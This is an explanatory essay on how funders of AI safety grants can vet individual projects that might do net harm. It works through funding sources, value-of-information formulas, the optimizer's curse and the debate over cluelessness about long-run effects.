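# Vetting individual AI safety projects when some may do harm

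## AI safety grants and how a project can do harm

AI safety is the work of keeping artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, whether through accident, misuse or a loss of human control over very capable systems. AI companies and governments do some of this work. Foundations and wealthy individuals fund much of the rest through grants to nonprofits, university researchers and people working alone. The largest such funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of the money it directs comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

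AI safety grants usually pay people to work full-time on a project, and the projects vary widely. MATS trains newcomers for research careers. METR tests what new AI models can do and how dangerous they might be. The Tarbell Center supports journalists who cover AI. Some projects reach funders as applications, and funders initiate others. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, lukeprog (2026), a senior member of Coefficient Giving's AI staff, describes colleagues who spot a gap, recruit a founder and help start an organisation to fill it. His wish list includes a credible scorecard of AI companies, more outside auditors, and technology for checking that the parties to an agreement on AI are keeping it.

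Each of these is a project, a specific piece of work by specific people that a funder can accept or reject. AI safety itself, like malaria, is a cause, a broad problem under which people group many projects. Donors often choose the cause first. A common way to compare causes is to score each one on importance (how much good it would do to solve the problem), tractability (how far extra effort would get) and neglectedness (how little others already spend on it). Transformer's March 2026 article *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* suggests that AI safety would probably not exist in its current form if donors had not judged it important, tractable and neglected.

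But the scores describe a whole cause, not the individual project a funder pays for. Often the only link between the two is a cause label, the name that a project's authors or funders attach to it, and one label can cover very different work. The OpenAI Foundation, a charity with a large stake in the company OpenAI, has a programme called AI Resilience for technical work that maximises AI's benefits and minimises its risks. That could include both a tool that gets products to market sooner and a test that holds them back. To find out which it is paying for, a funder has to vet the project, which means investigating it before funding it and estimating both its value and its possible harms.

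The usual measure of that value is expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value times its probability. Suppose a research team asks for $1 million. The funder sees a 10% chance that the team produces a method worth 100 units of benefit, a 5% chance that the work backfires and does 40 units of damage, and an 85% chance that nothing much comes of it. The expected value is 0.10 × 100 − 0.05 × 40 + 0.85 × 0, or 8 units. Now suppose the funder makes a few phone calls and learns that the chance of backfiring is 30%, with the chance of success unchanged. The expected value becomes 0.10 × 100 − 0.30 × 40, or −2 units. The project is now bad on balance, even though the most likely outcome is still that nothing much comes of it.

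### Two meanings of a negative project

People who argue about grants use "negative" in two senses. In the first, a project is worse than the next best use of the money. Suppose the funder's next best use of that $1 million would yield 10 units. The original version of the project, at 8 units, then falls below the funding bar, which is the least expected value per dollar at which the funder will make a grant. Funding it would be a mild mistake, since the world would still be 8 units better off than if the money had never been spent. In the second sense, a project does outright harm. The version at −2 units leaves the world worse off than if the money had never been spent.

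A funder may reject a project because its expected return is too low, even if it doesn't think the project would do harm. Scott Alexander, a blogger who sometimes evaluates grants for another funder, told lukeprog he could name five organisations able to absorb another $10 million in ways he thought net positive. Part of the reason Coefficient Giving had not filled the gap was that a group might be able to spend more in "net-positive ways, but not above our ROI bar" (ROI is return on investment). An applicant rejected without reasons can't tell whether the project fell below that bar or was judged harmful.

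Vetting is a serious subject because of the second sense. If every AI safety project were worth at least zero, a donor could fund projects across the whole cause without vetting them, and the worst result would be waste. A useless grant loses only what the money would have done elsewhere, but harm has no such limit, and a $50,000 project can in principle do damage far out of proportion to its budget. Even in the small example, a funder who funds the alternative instead of the 8-unit project gains 2 units, while one who funds it instead of the −2 project gains 12, made up of the 10 units the alternative produces and the 2 units of damage avoided.

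So it matters how widely the values of projects spread around their average (their dispersion), and above all how much of that spread lies below zero (the negative tail). The negative tail contains the projects that do harm, including the few that may do great harm.

### Ways a safety project can do harm

The most familiar worry is that safety research speeds up AI capabilities. "Capability" can mean what a system is able to do, or how well people can get what they want out of it. Safety research improves the second almost by definition, since its purpose is to make systems do what people intend, and a system that reliably follows instructions is also a better product. Some safety research may also improve the first. For instance, teaching a machine to infer human preferences could require it to understand people much better. How much a grant contributes to this harm depends on what would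 have happened without it. If companies have a commercial reason to do the same research anyway, outside money changes little for good or ill. The funder is more fully responsible for both the benefit and the damage when companies have no such reason, as with very abstract work.

A safety project can also do harm more subtly, by creating false assurance. Suppose a company will release a system only if it puts the chance of disaster below 5%. It correctly estimates the chance at 20% and holds back. A safety project then fixes the visible faults, and the company lowers its estimate to 3% and releases the system, when the true chance is 10%. The project made the system safer, but it also led to a release that took the world from no exposure to a 10% chance of disaster. The company's limit is also probably looser than the one the public would choose, because the company would bear only a small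 part of the damage.

How much this argument should worry a funder depends on how AI systems fail. If failures get worse gradually as systems become more capable, fixing the early ones is good practice for fixing later ones, and nearly all such work helps. But if the dangerous failures appear suddenly, in systems that had seemed fine, fixing the early ones may mostly have removed warnings of the danger.

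Money can make false assurance likelier. An auditor that depends on donations from the staff of the company it audits has a reason to be gentle. Transformer found that nonprofits handle this very differently: METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives, Epoch AI does accept money from large AI labs, and several others had published no policy on gifts from lab employees. (Transformer has an interest of its own to declare, and does. Its primary funder is Coefficient Giving.)

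Projects that try to change laws or opinions can discredit a policy or the people who advocate it. An exaggerated forecast or a clumsy campaign may lead legislators to associate a sound proposal with cranks, making it harder for better-prepared advocates to persuade them later. The source of a project's funding can have the same effect. In a comment that Transformer quotes, one forum user warned that critics could easily cast groups funded by AI company staff as "a lobbying arm of Anthropic equity holders".

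Other projects release dangerous information. To show that a safeguard fails, a team generally has to break it, and a careful account of how it did so also tells others how to do it. The same goes for research on how AI might help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. Nobody can take back such a publication, unlike most other mistakes a grantee can make.

Less dramatically, a project can draw people and money away from better work. Diverting money is negative only in the first sense. Diverting people can do real harm, because when a mediocre project hires three good researchers, whatever they would otherwise have done is lost, and that loss doesn't appear in the project's accounts. The harm can also last, because a doubtful programme can be hard for a funder to stop once people earn their living from it. They will defend the work, and they are often the only ones who know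 enough to judge it.

Finally, a safety project can increase competition to build AI, which leaves developers less time for testing. A group that sets out to build AI more responsibly than existing companies adds another competitor. A demonstration of a new system's abilities, meant to alarm governments, may persuade some of them to try to build such systems first.

All six arguments are about how a project could do harm, and on their own they don't establish how often the harm occurs or how large it is. Most real projects would do some good and some harm, and whether the net effect is good depends on which is larger. Still, the concern extends even to Coefficient Giving, the most experienced funder in the field. One reader replied to lukeprog's appeal for staff by remarking that Coefficient Giving's grant to OpenAI looks "fairly terrible" in hindsight.

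### How much money is at stake

Coefficient Giving expects to direct about $1 billion from Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, to AI grants in 2026, according to lukeprog. It also advises dozens of other AI safety funders. The $1 billion is a steep rise from its past giving, which AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) puts at a little over $8 billion since 2014 across all causes, including global health and animal welfare.

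Only the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time staff worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants, according to a rough estimate from March 2026. If they handled only Coefficient Giving's $1 billion, each would be responsible for $17 million to $33 million a year. Lukeprog expects a new recruit to move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Funders and their critics disagree about whether this makes grantmakers the scarce resource, but either way they have limited time for each decision.

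Far larger sums may be on the way to charities from people who owned shares in Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, before the stock began trading on 19 November 2026. Before long, they will be able to sell their shares or give them away. Anthropic (2026) reported gross proceeds of about $93.5 billion from the offering, at $83 a share, and about $26.0 billion more from a private sale of stock to seven technology companies. Nearly all of that money went to Anthropic itself.

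Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offering price. In March, when investors valued the company at $380 billion, Transformer put the same pledge at $37.8 billion. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, points out that Anthropic's filing describes the pledges as non-binding expressions of intent, and that the founders have not settled the timing, amounts or recipients. The founders may also have to wait up to a year to sell most of their stock.

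There are two other pools of money besides the founders' pledge. Anthropic has put 5% of its shares, worth about $74 billion at the closing price on 23 November, into a Public Benefit Fund and has announced no timetable for spending it. Employees have pledged stock worth perhaps $23 billion, and the company matches each pledged share with up to three of its own. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their holdings until spring 2027.

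Nobody knows how much of this will reach AI safety. The share price may fall, and the donors may change their minds or prefer other causes, such as malaria nets. In 2022 the crypto exchange FTX collapsed in fraud, and nonprofits that had counted on promised grants from its foundation had to do without them. But even one per cent of the founders' pledge each year, at the offering price, would be $1.12 billion, more than Coefficient Giving expects to spend on AI in 2026.

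The OpenAI Foundation is another very large funder, but so far it has given money slowly. It held about $167 billion in assets at the end of 2025, according to a tax filing obtained by the *New York Times* and described in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It made about $41 million in grants that year. Nearly all of that went to 208 community organisations across the United States, according to the Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*, in which it also promises to spend at least $1 billion over the following year.

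Grantmaking has since sped up. By early December 2026 the foundation had approved $1 billion in grant commitments within eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*, a Chinese news brief. Fortune (2026) lists health research among the purposes of the new money, along with AI's effects on jobs, the economy and children's mental health. The health research is plainly not AI safety, and whether the other purposes count depends on who is classifying them.

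Anyone giving money on this scale faces four questions. How valuable is it to evaluate each project before funding it, given that evaluation takes time and evaluators make mistakes? When is it safe to fund by cause without evaluating individual projects? What happens to a harmful project when many funders decide on it independently and any one of them can fund it? How should a funder weigh a few very large successes against the harm that other grants may do?

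## What checking a project is worth: the calculation

Suppose that half the projects reaching a funder are worth 4 units each, the other half are worth −2, and only investigation can tell them apart. These values are net of the best other use of the money, so turning down a −2 project leaves the world 2 units better off than funding it. A funder who pays for everything gets 1 unit per project on average. A funder who could see the true values would pay only for the good half and get 0.5 × 4, or 2 units per project considered. Vetting that revealed the true values would therefore add 1 unit per project, all from rejecting the −2 projects.

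If the bad half had been worth +1 instead, vetting would have added nothing, because the funder would have funded those projects anyway. Information is worth paying for only if it might change a decision. Health researchers have turned this idea into a working method. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* (Jackson, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) explains how to value a study by estimating how much it would reduce the chance of choosing the wrong policy.

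### Perfect vetting

Write X for a project's value net of the best other use of the money, and E[X] for the average of X over all the projects a funder might see. Without vetting, the funder knows only the average. It funds everything if the average is positive and nothing if the average is negative, so it gets E[X] or zero, whichever is larger. With perfect vetting it takes each project with a positive X and refuses the rest, which yields the average of max(X, 0). The difference is what perfect vetting is worth:

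Value of perfect vetting = E[max(X, 0)] − max(E[X], 0)

This quantity is generally called the expected value of perfect information. Lee, Gustafson and Sadatsafavi (2023), in *Closed-Form Solution of the Unit Normal Loss Integral in 2 Dimensions*, calculated it for a trial of three inhaler treatments for chronic lung disease. Valuing a year of healthy life at $50,000, they found that the single-inhaler treatment was the most cost-effective in 80% of simulated re-runs of the data. Removing the remaining doubt would still have been worth about 1,000 Canadian dollars per patient.

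When the average project is worth funding, the formula simplifies to the average loss that vetting prevents. That loss can't exceed what the money would have achieved elsewhere, unless some projects do outright harm.

To get numbers out of the formula, one has to assume how project values spread. The usual assumption is a normal distribution, the bell curve, which needs only a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The standard deviation measures dispersion, and about two thirds of projects lie within one σ of the mean. Then

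E[max(X, 0)] = μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) that lies below z, and φ(z) is the height of that curve at z. Lee and colleagues trace the expression to work by Raiffa and Schlaifer in the 1960s.

If a cause's average project is worth 1 unit and the spread is small (σ = 1), perfect vetting yields Φ(1) + φ(1) = 0.84 + 0.24 = 1.08 units per project. Funding everything yields 1.00, so vetting adds only about 0.08. About 16% of the projects are worth less than zero, but most of them only slightly less.

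If the average stays at 1 but σ rises to 3, Φ(1/3) is 0.63 and φ(1/3) is 0.377, so perfect vetting yields 0.63 + 3 × 0.377, or 1.76. The gain is 0.76 per project, nine times what it was with the smaller σ. About 37% of projects now fall below zero, by 2 units on average.

If every one of those failures were instead worth exactly zero, funding everything would already yield 1.76, and vetting would add nothing. When the money has no other good use, the whole gain from vetting comes from rejecting projects that would do net harm.

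When a cause's average project is not worth funding, the default is to refuse, and vetting adds value by finding the exceptions. With μ = −1 and σ = 3, vetting adds 0.76, the same as with μ = 1. It adds the most, about 1.20, when the average is zero. Someone mildly sceptical about AI safety therefore has as much reason to vet individual projects as someone mildly enthusiastic about it.

### Imperfect vetting

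Real evaluators make mistakes. The closest well-studied case comes from technology companies, which test a change to a product by showing it to a random group of users. Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs*, studied such tests at Netflix, where the effects of new ideas centre on roughly zero but vary widely. The company wants to launch the good ideas and drop the bad ones, but each test gives only the true effect plus some random error.

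A grant evaluator is in the same position, with interviews and references in place of user data. Let vetting accuracy, ρ, be the correlation between the evaluator's estimates and the true values, so that 1 is perfect and 0 is useless. The best use of an estimate is to move from the average towards it, but only part of the way:

Revised value = μ + ρ² × (estimate − μ)

Across many projects, these revised values have a standard deviation of ρσ, which is smaller than the true spread, σ. The funder can act only on the revised values, so replacing σ with ρσ in the same formula gives the worth of imperfect vetting. Sudijono and colleagues use an equivalent expression for the return on a test.

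Halving the accuracy to ρ = 0.5 cuts the gain in the σ = 3 example by about 70%, from 0.76 to about 0.23. At ρ = 0.25 the gain is only 0.03, because a weak signal seldom overturns the default. Sudijono and colleagues describe the same pattern in product tests when the average idea is slightly bad. The return on a test grows slowly at first, then faster, and then levels off. A quick look at an application may therefore have much less than half the value of a thorough one.

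### Choosing a cause or choosing a project

Many donors put most of their thought into picking a cause. The formula makes it possible to compare that effort with vetting. Let the average project be worth 1 unit in cause A and 0.5 in cause B, with σ = 3 in both. The yields per project considered are:

| Vetting accuracy (ρ) | Cause A | Cause B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no vetting) | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 1.03 | 0.61 |
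| 0.5 | 1.23 | 0.88 |
| 0.75 | 1.48 | 1.17 |
| 1 (perfect) | 1.76 | 1.46 |

A donor who picks the worse cause but vets its projects perfectly gets 1.46, compared with 1.00 for a donor who picks the better cause and funds everything in it. With an accuracy of 0.5, the vetting donor gets only 0.88. The two donors break even at an accuracy of about 0.6. So careful selection can make up for a cause half as good on average, but it has to be more accurate than many funders can safely assume theirs is.

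The choice of cause still matters, because vetted A has the highest value in the table, but it matters less with vetting. Moving from B to A is worth 0.50 to a donor who doesn't vet and 0.30 to one who vets perfectly.

These numbers are illustrative; nobody has measured the mean or spread of AI safety projects' value in any such unit. A funder who thinks σ is nearer 1 than 3 should conclude that vetting matters little. The comparison also assumes that the best alternative use of the money can absorb whatever the vetting donor holds back.

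### When the tails are heavy

The value of AI safety projects may not follow a bell curve, in which extreme values are very rare. Lee and colleagues warn that their formula can mislead when the values are not normally distributed. Suppose that, of a hundred projects, ninety-nine are worth 2 units each and one is worth −98. The average is again 1, so funding everything looks sound. Perfect vetting adds 0.98 per project, all of it from catching the one harmful project. An evaluator who is very bad at ranking the other ninety-nine could still be very valuable for spotting that one, and a single figure for accuracy would not show this.

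Worley (2019), in *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment*, argues that alignment research has a lopsided distribution of this kind. (Alignment is the problem of making a very capable AI system pursue what people want.) Worley reasons that dismissing a method that would have worked delays safe AI a little, while trusting a method that fails leads to an astronomical loss. Funders who accept this should turn down doubtful research programmes, even if that means losing some good ones.

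The argument depends on developers waiting until a safe method exists. If they build the systems anyway, failing to fund a good method could do as much harm as trusting a bad one. Other people could also catch a mistake during the many steps between funding research and a company relying on the result. Worley's asymmetry seems strongest for grants that fund work leading directly to a decision about releasing a system, such as an audit, and weaker for early theoretical work.

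Heavy tails on the good side, by contrast, favor lighter checks on more projects. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2020) found in *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* that a company should try many ideas in small, cheap tests if most of the gains come from rare, unpredictable successes. If the tails are thinner, a few large and careful tests are better.

### The optimizer's curse

An evaluator whose estimates are right on average will still tend to be disappointed by the projects she picks, because she is more likely to pick projects she has overestimated. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*.

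The overestimate from picking the best-looking option can be large. Lukeprog's older essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes a textbook calculation in which every option is really worth zero. An evaluator who picks the best-looking of three options will overestimate its value by about 0.85 standard deviations of her errors. With thirty options, she will overestimate it by about two standard deviations. One of the essay's examples is a charity evaluator who feels sceptical on hearing that work on AI risk has astronomical expected value. Lukeprog concludes that some scepticism is justified.

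The curse weakens as the real differences between the options grow, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler first thought. *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (2007) replaced the results of a faulty simulation. When the true values of three options are one standard deviation of estimation error apart, the evaluator picks the best one 73% of the time and overestimates the value of her choice by 0.54 on average, compared with 0.22 in the original paper.

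Smith and Winkler's remedy is to shrink each estimate towards the average before comparing projects, as the formula for the revised value does. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by the co-author of an overlapping paper published a year after theirs, notes that both papers rely on the same kind of statistical model.

Shrinking estimates can reverse a ranking. Suppose that in cause A, an established team's project has an estimate of 5 with an accuracy of 0.9, and a speculative project has an estimate of 8 with an accuracy of 0.5. Their revised values are 1 + 0.81 × 4 = 4.24 and 1 + 0.25 × 7 = 2.75, so the established team's project is the better bet despite its lower estimate.

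The adjustment also keeps funders from rejecting projects because of weak criticism. Suppose an evaluator with an accuracy of 0.5 puts a cause A project at −2. Its revised value is 1 + 0.25 × (−3), or 0.25, so the funder should still pay for it. A funder who instead takes every estimate at face value, rejecting whatever scores below zero, gets 1.16 per project at that accuracy, compared with 1.23 with the adjustment. Below an accuracy of about 0.38, taking estimates at face value is worse than not vetting at all, because it rejects too many good projects. At an accuracy of 0.25, for example, the funder gets 0.83 per project, compared with 1.00 without vetting.

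It is hard to know how far to shrink an estimate. The right amount depends on the average and spread of projects' true values and on the evaluator's accuracy, and a funder of new kinds of work has little data on any of these. If a few projects have enormous true value, an enormous estimate is more likely to be real and should be shrunk less. It should be shrunk more if the evaluator occasionally makes enormous errors. *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* argues that such statistical corrections are often unrealistic where people poorly understand their own uncertainty, and that precise probabilities are the wrong tool there. That is a fair objection to exact corrections, but refusing to shrink is also a choice, because taking an estimate at face value assumes an accuracy of 1.

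### When vetting is not worth its cost

Jackson and colleagues' basic test is that a study is worth doing if the information it is likely to produce is worth more than the study costs. We can apply this to grants by defining one unit as the good that the grant's budget would do in its best other use. A gain of 0.23 units is then worth $11,500 on a $50,000 grant and $230,000 on a $1 million grant.

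A quick way to rule out vetting is to check whether it would cost more than perfect information is worth. *A Pragmatic Bayesian Adaptive Trial Design Based on the Value of Information* uses this test as a rule for stopping medical trials early. For a $50,000 grant in the cause with σ = 1, perfect vetting is worth about $4,000, so an investigation that costs more than that is not worth doing, however good the evaluator.

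Vetting costs more than the evaluator's salary, because the evaluator could spend the time on other work. If each grantmaker is responsible for $17 million to $33 million a year, they have to cover roughly $340,000 to $660,000 in a working week. Spending a week on one $50,000 application leaves several larger ones unexamined. On these figures, a funder should approve or reject most small grants quickly. The exception is a small grant that could do great harm, such as one to publish a way around a safeguard. Its spread of possible outcomes is much wider than you would expect from its budget, so vetting it is worth more.

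Delay reduces the benefit of vetting. At an accuracy of 0.5, vetting in cause A raises the yield from 1.00 to 1.23, but this gain disappears if waiting for the decision lowers the value of every funded project by more than about 18%. A project meant to inform a vote next month could easily lose that much.

Vetting also takes applicants' time. *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (2024) cites work on science funding schemes that cost as much as they give out. *Rethinking Resource Allocation in Science* (2019) cites a study reporting that peer review at NSERC, a Canadian science funder, cost more than giving every qualified researcher a basic grant. Weak projects in ordinary science mostly waste money, so these comparisons leave out the prevention of harm, which is the most important benefit of vetting when projects can do harm.

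*A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) reports that the European Research Council, the British Academy and the Volkswagen Foundation have all drawn lots among proposals that clear a minimum standard. It objects that such a lottery can pass over a proposal that is clearly stronger than one that gets funded. Still, screening proposals and then drawing lots makes sense if reviewers can recognise bad proposals but can't reliably rank the good ones. In a cause where a few projects could do great harm, most of the value of vetting comes from screening out bad proposals.

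### A small first grant as a test

Often the cheapest way to learn about a project is to fund a small part of it. *Test & Roll* (2018) studies the marketing version of this approach, in which a company tries two options on some of its customers and then gives everyone else the winner. A larger trial makes the final choice more reliable but leaves fewer customers to benefit from it.

Suppose a funder pays out 10% of a grant, reviews the work, and then decides on the other 90%, and that seeing the work raises accuracy to 0.8. In cause A, the first tenth yields the unvetted average of 1.00 per unit of funding and the rest yields 1.54, for a total of 0.1 × 1.00 + 0.9 × 1.54 = 1.49. Judging the same project on paper, at an accuracy of 0.5, yields 1.23.

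Staged funding can also make it worthwhile to try projects that look unpromising. If the average project is worth −1, with σ still at 3, a funder who doesn't vet should refuse them all and gets zero. Under the same two-stage plan, the first tenth of the funding loses 0.10 per project, but continuing only the projects that pass review adds 0.49, for a net gain of 0.39.

All of this assumes that harm grows with spending and becomes visible before the review. That may be true of a project that slowly draws researchers away from better work, but not of one that could release dangerous information in its first month, which the funder has to vet before paying anything. A first grant can also be too small to produce evidence strong enough to change the plan. And a review is useful only if the funder is willing to stop funding the project.

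### Whether anyone can judge the long run

Some philosophers doubt that vetting can be at all accurate where it matters most. An AI safety grant is meant to affect the whole future, and an evaluator can't check most of its effects.

Hilary Greaves distinguishes a harmless form of this problem from a serious one. In the harmless form, an act has countless accidental effects, such as changing who meets whom, but we have no more reason to expect them to be bad than good, so they cancel in expectation. In the serious form, which she calls complex cluelessness, we have systematic reasons to expect both good and bad effects and no principled way to weigh them. For example, a safety technique may prevent accidents but also bring forward the release of more dangerous systems. These effects don't cancel by symmetry, and it is hard to say which is larger.

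Anthony DiGiovanni goes further, with an argument from unawareness: many of the most important consequences of an action have not occurred to anyone, and people who try to improve the far future keep discovering considerations that reverse their earlier conclusions. DiGiovanni argues that we can't justifiably assume the unknown effects cancel out. We should then estimate a project's total value as a wide range, and if that range runs from well below zero to well above, impartial concern for everyone gives no reason to fund the project or to refuse it.

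In the formula, ρ is near zero, so vetting is worth almost nothing. But the argument counts equally against funding everything in a cause without vetting. That makes sense only if μ is positive, and the sign of μ is as uncertain as the sign of any one project's value. DiGiovanni would add that neither number has a precise value.

One reply is that human judgment about the long run must be at least slightly better than chance. That isn't enough to justify vetting if the average project in a cause is clearly good. With μ = 1, σ = 3 and ρ = 0.1, the gain is less than 0.0001 units per project. If the average is zero, though, the same weak ability to judge projects gains 0.12 units per project. It is therefore most useful to someone who has no idea whether the cause as a whole does good. DiGiovanni answers that nobody has shown that human judgment is even slightly better than chance, because the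 biases that shape which considerations people notice could push their judgment either way.

Another common reply is a wager that a funder loses nothing by acting as though cluelessness were false, because if it is true, no choice is better than any other on impartial grounds. DiGiovanni objects that people have other values, such as honesty and compassion, which they could still act on if they could not calculate what is impartially best. A funder who takes the wager could override those values without any impartial benefit.

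In August 2026 a competition on the Effective Altruism Forum drew 76 essays responding to DiGiovanni's argument. In *Results: Cluelessness Critiques Competition*, Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report that the three judges, including DiGiovanni, saw promise in the winners but had not significantly changed their minds. No entry received the prize of up to $50,000 for outstanding work.

Elliott Thornley won with an argument that a clueless funder can still rule some options out. Suppose there are two defensible ways of weighing the long run. Project P scores 10 on one and −10 on the other, project Q scores the reverse, and project R scores −1 on both. Neither P nor Q beats R on both weightings, but tossing a coin between them does, because its expected score is 0 on each. The funder therefore has a reason not to choose R. Jesse Clifton, another judge, admired the argument but thought it gave little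 guidance on what to choose, since a project that is best on one weighting may be terrible on another.

Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, proposed treating preference as a matter of degree. If a project's value lies somewhere between −2 and 10, the midpoint is 4, which counts as fairly strong support for funding it over doing nothing, even though the range includes harm. Clifton doubted that anyone could say where such a range begins and ends. Of the winning ideas, Vinding's is the most usable for a funder, because vetting could move the midpoint or narrow the range without establishing whether the project's value is positive or negative.

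The other second-place essay defended a form of bracketing, which means deciding based on the people whose interests one can judge and ignoring those about whom one is clueless. A funder could then vet for identifiable harms, such as giving criminals a working attack method, and set the far future aside. DiGiovanni thought the essay improved the case for bracketing but doubted that it would guide action in practice. He pointed out that even a donation for malaria nets seems good for some people in the far future and bad for others, and that bracketing does not make clear how to weigh them.

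## Why a cause label does not settle a project's value

A donor who funds everything in a cause is treating the cause's name as evidence about the projects under it. The name is some evidence, because if AI could kill everyone, work on AI safety can affect far more lives than most charity can, but that work could either help or harm people.

### Two heavy tails

Effective altruism is a movement that looks for ways to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. Much of its appeal depends on what Kokotajlo and Oprea (2020), in *Counterproductive Altruism*, call the Heavy Tail Hypothesis, the claim that the best causes, interventions and charities do orders of magnitude more good than average ones and account for a substantial part of the good altruists do. (An intervention is a way of tackling a problem, such as handing out bednets against malaria.) Kokotajlo and Oprea argue that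 the usual reasons for believing this are also reasons to expect a heavy negative tail, in which a few interventions do orders of magnitude more harm than mildly harmful ones.

One common reason a cause label does not settle a project's value is that the market for charity is inefficient. Investors quickly buy up unusually good opportunities because they profit from finding them. Donors don't, so an excellent charity can go unfunded for years. A harmful charity can also survive for years because its donors are not the people it harms.

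One of the new arguments in *Counterproductive Altruism* is that the effect of a bednet programme is roughly the product of many quantities, such as how many nets arrive, how many people sleep under them and how common malaria is. Products of many independent quantities tend to follow a log-normal distribution, in which a few values are far larger than the rest.

This alone doesn't establish a negative tail, since a log-normal quantity is never below zero. The argument needs at least one factor that can be negative, and AI policy has an obvious one. The effect of a campaign depends on how many legislators it reaches, how far it moves them, how much the resulting law changes what companies do, and whether that change makes a disaster less or more likely. The first three factors set the size of the effect and the last sets its sign, so the same factors that would make a helpful campaign's effect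 large would make a harmful one's equally large.

Another argument is that a project can do harm by crowding out a better one. Suppose a group tries to secure something very valuable, such as an international agreement on testing AI systems, and a more competent group might have taken up the task if the first had stayed away. If the first group fails where the other would have succeeded, the world loses the whole agreement, so the harm is as large as the benefit would have been.

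The two outcomes need not be equally likely, though, and Kokotajlo and Oprea allow that backfiring may be less likely. Suppose the agreement is worth 1,000 units. If the group has a 3% chance of winning an agreement that nobody else would have won, and a 1% chance of spoiling one that somebody else would have won, its expected value is 30 − 10, or 20 units. If the percentages are swapped, it is −20. The argument shows how harmful a project could be, but not how many projects are harmful.

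### What an importance score measures

If projects can either help or harm, both the possible benefits and the possible harms are larger in a more important cause. Suppose a project's value is the importance of the problem multiplied by the fraction of the problem it solves, which is negative if the project makes the problem worse. Let the fractions average 1%, with a standard deviation of 3%. In a cause whose importance is 100 units, the average project is worth 1 unit and the standard deviation is 3, as in cause A earlier. In a cause whose importance is 1,000 units, the average is 10 and the standard deviation is 30.

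The same share of projects does harm in both causes, because multiplying a project's value by ten doesn't change whether it is positive or negative. But the average harmful project does 20 units of damage in the more important cause and 2 in the other. If the money has no other good use, perfect vetting gains 7.6 units per project instead of 0.76, while a phone call to a referee takes the same time. Vetting is therefore worth more in the more important cause. If the average fraction were negative, funding everything in that cause would do ten times as much damage as funding everything in the other.

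The tractability and neglectedness scores also don't show whether a project does good or harm. Tractability is scored on the assumption that extra effort helps. In a neglected field, a poor project has fewer competent rivals to crowd out, but there are also fewer people to notice its mistakes.

### The best project or the average one

Kokotajlo and Oprea dispute a claim by William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, that one can approximate the value of a class of interventions by the value of its best member. They reply that one has to look at the worst members too, and that a class can be harmful overall even if almost every member does good. For instance, if ninety-eight projects are worth 1 unit each, one is worth 500 and one is worth −700, then ninety-nine of the hundred do good but the average value is about −1.

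Which of them is right depends on whether the funder can tell good projects from bad ones. A funder who can find the project worth 500 and fund only that one can ignore the other ninety-nine, while a funder who chooses by label gets the average of all hundred. So MacAskill's rule suits a donor who vets well, but it is dangerous for one who uses it as a reason not to vet.

The philosopher Michael Plant reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. In his doctoral thesis, he treats causes as problems and interventions as solutions, and argues that nobody can evaluate a problem on its own. Asking whether cause X is more promising than cause Y means asking whether the best available solutions to X are more cost-effective than the best available solutions to Y. Anyone who ranks causes has therefore already judged interventions, perhaps without noticing.

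Plant allows that one can sometimes judge all the solutions to a problem at once. The problem may be too small for any solution to be worth the effort, other people may be about to solve it anyway, or it may be impossible to solve. Importance, neglectedness and tractability can therefore each rule out a cause. They can't show that a cause is good to fund, which requires looking at particular solutions, first by rough intuition and then with explicit estimates. Ruling out a cause is also risky, since a donor who dismisses it after overlooking its best solution has little reason to look again.

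One objection is that funders care about more than the single best solution. The best one can absorb only so much money, and some people are better suited to the second best. Somebody deciding which skills to learn or which professional network to build has to commit to a field before knowing which projects it will produce. Another objection is that nobody can survey every solution to every problem, so everyone uses shortcuts. Before anyone had compared all the alternatives, Plant himself founded an institute to study how to make people happier. Both objections are fair, but they support using causes to decide where to look for projects, not funding every project found there.

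### What each level of comparison does well

In 2025 the research group Rethink Priorities estimated how ten organisations connected with effective altruism divide their research on priorities. About 89% of staff time went into comparing interventions within one cause, 9% into ranking causes, and 2% into comparing interventions across causes.

Rethink Priorities sees advantages in ranking causes. There are fewer causes than interventions, and looking at the whole list can reveal a field that people would otherwise miss. A researcher who lists only familiar interventions may think of every neglected tropical disease and never of AI. It can also be easier to say how much the world would gain from preventing an AI disaster than how much a given project would contribute. But ranking causes can become a dispute between competing intuitions, and it tends to overlook practical questions such as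 whether any competent organisation is ready to do the work.

Comparing interventions within a cause lets specialists judge similar projects by the same measures, often with real data. But it can also lead people to perfect a plan in a field that was never the best place for the money. Rethink Priorities concludes that the right mix of comparing causes and comparing interventions depends partly on which vary more. It makes sense to concentrate on choosing the cause when causes differ a lot and the interventions within each are similar, and to compare interventions directly when they differ more than causes do.

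One reader pointed out that shared uncertainties cancel when a funder compares projects within a cause. Two AI safety projects may both depend on how soon very capable AI arrives, but whichever is better if it arrives in five years may well also be better if it takes fifty. This helps a funder rank the projects but not decide whether either is better than nothing, because doubt about whether such work does good applies to both.

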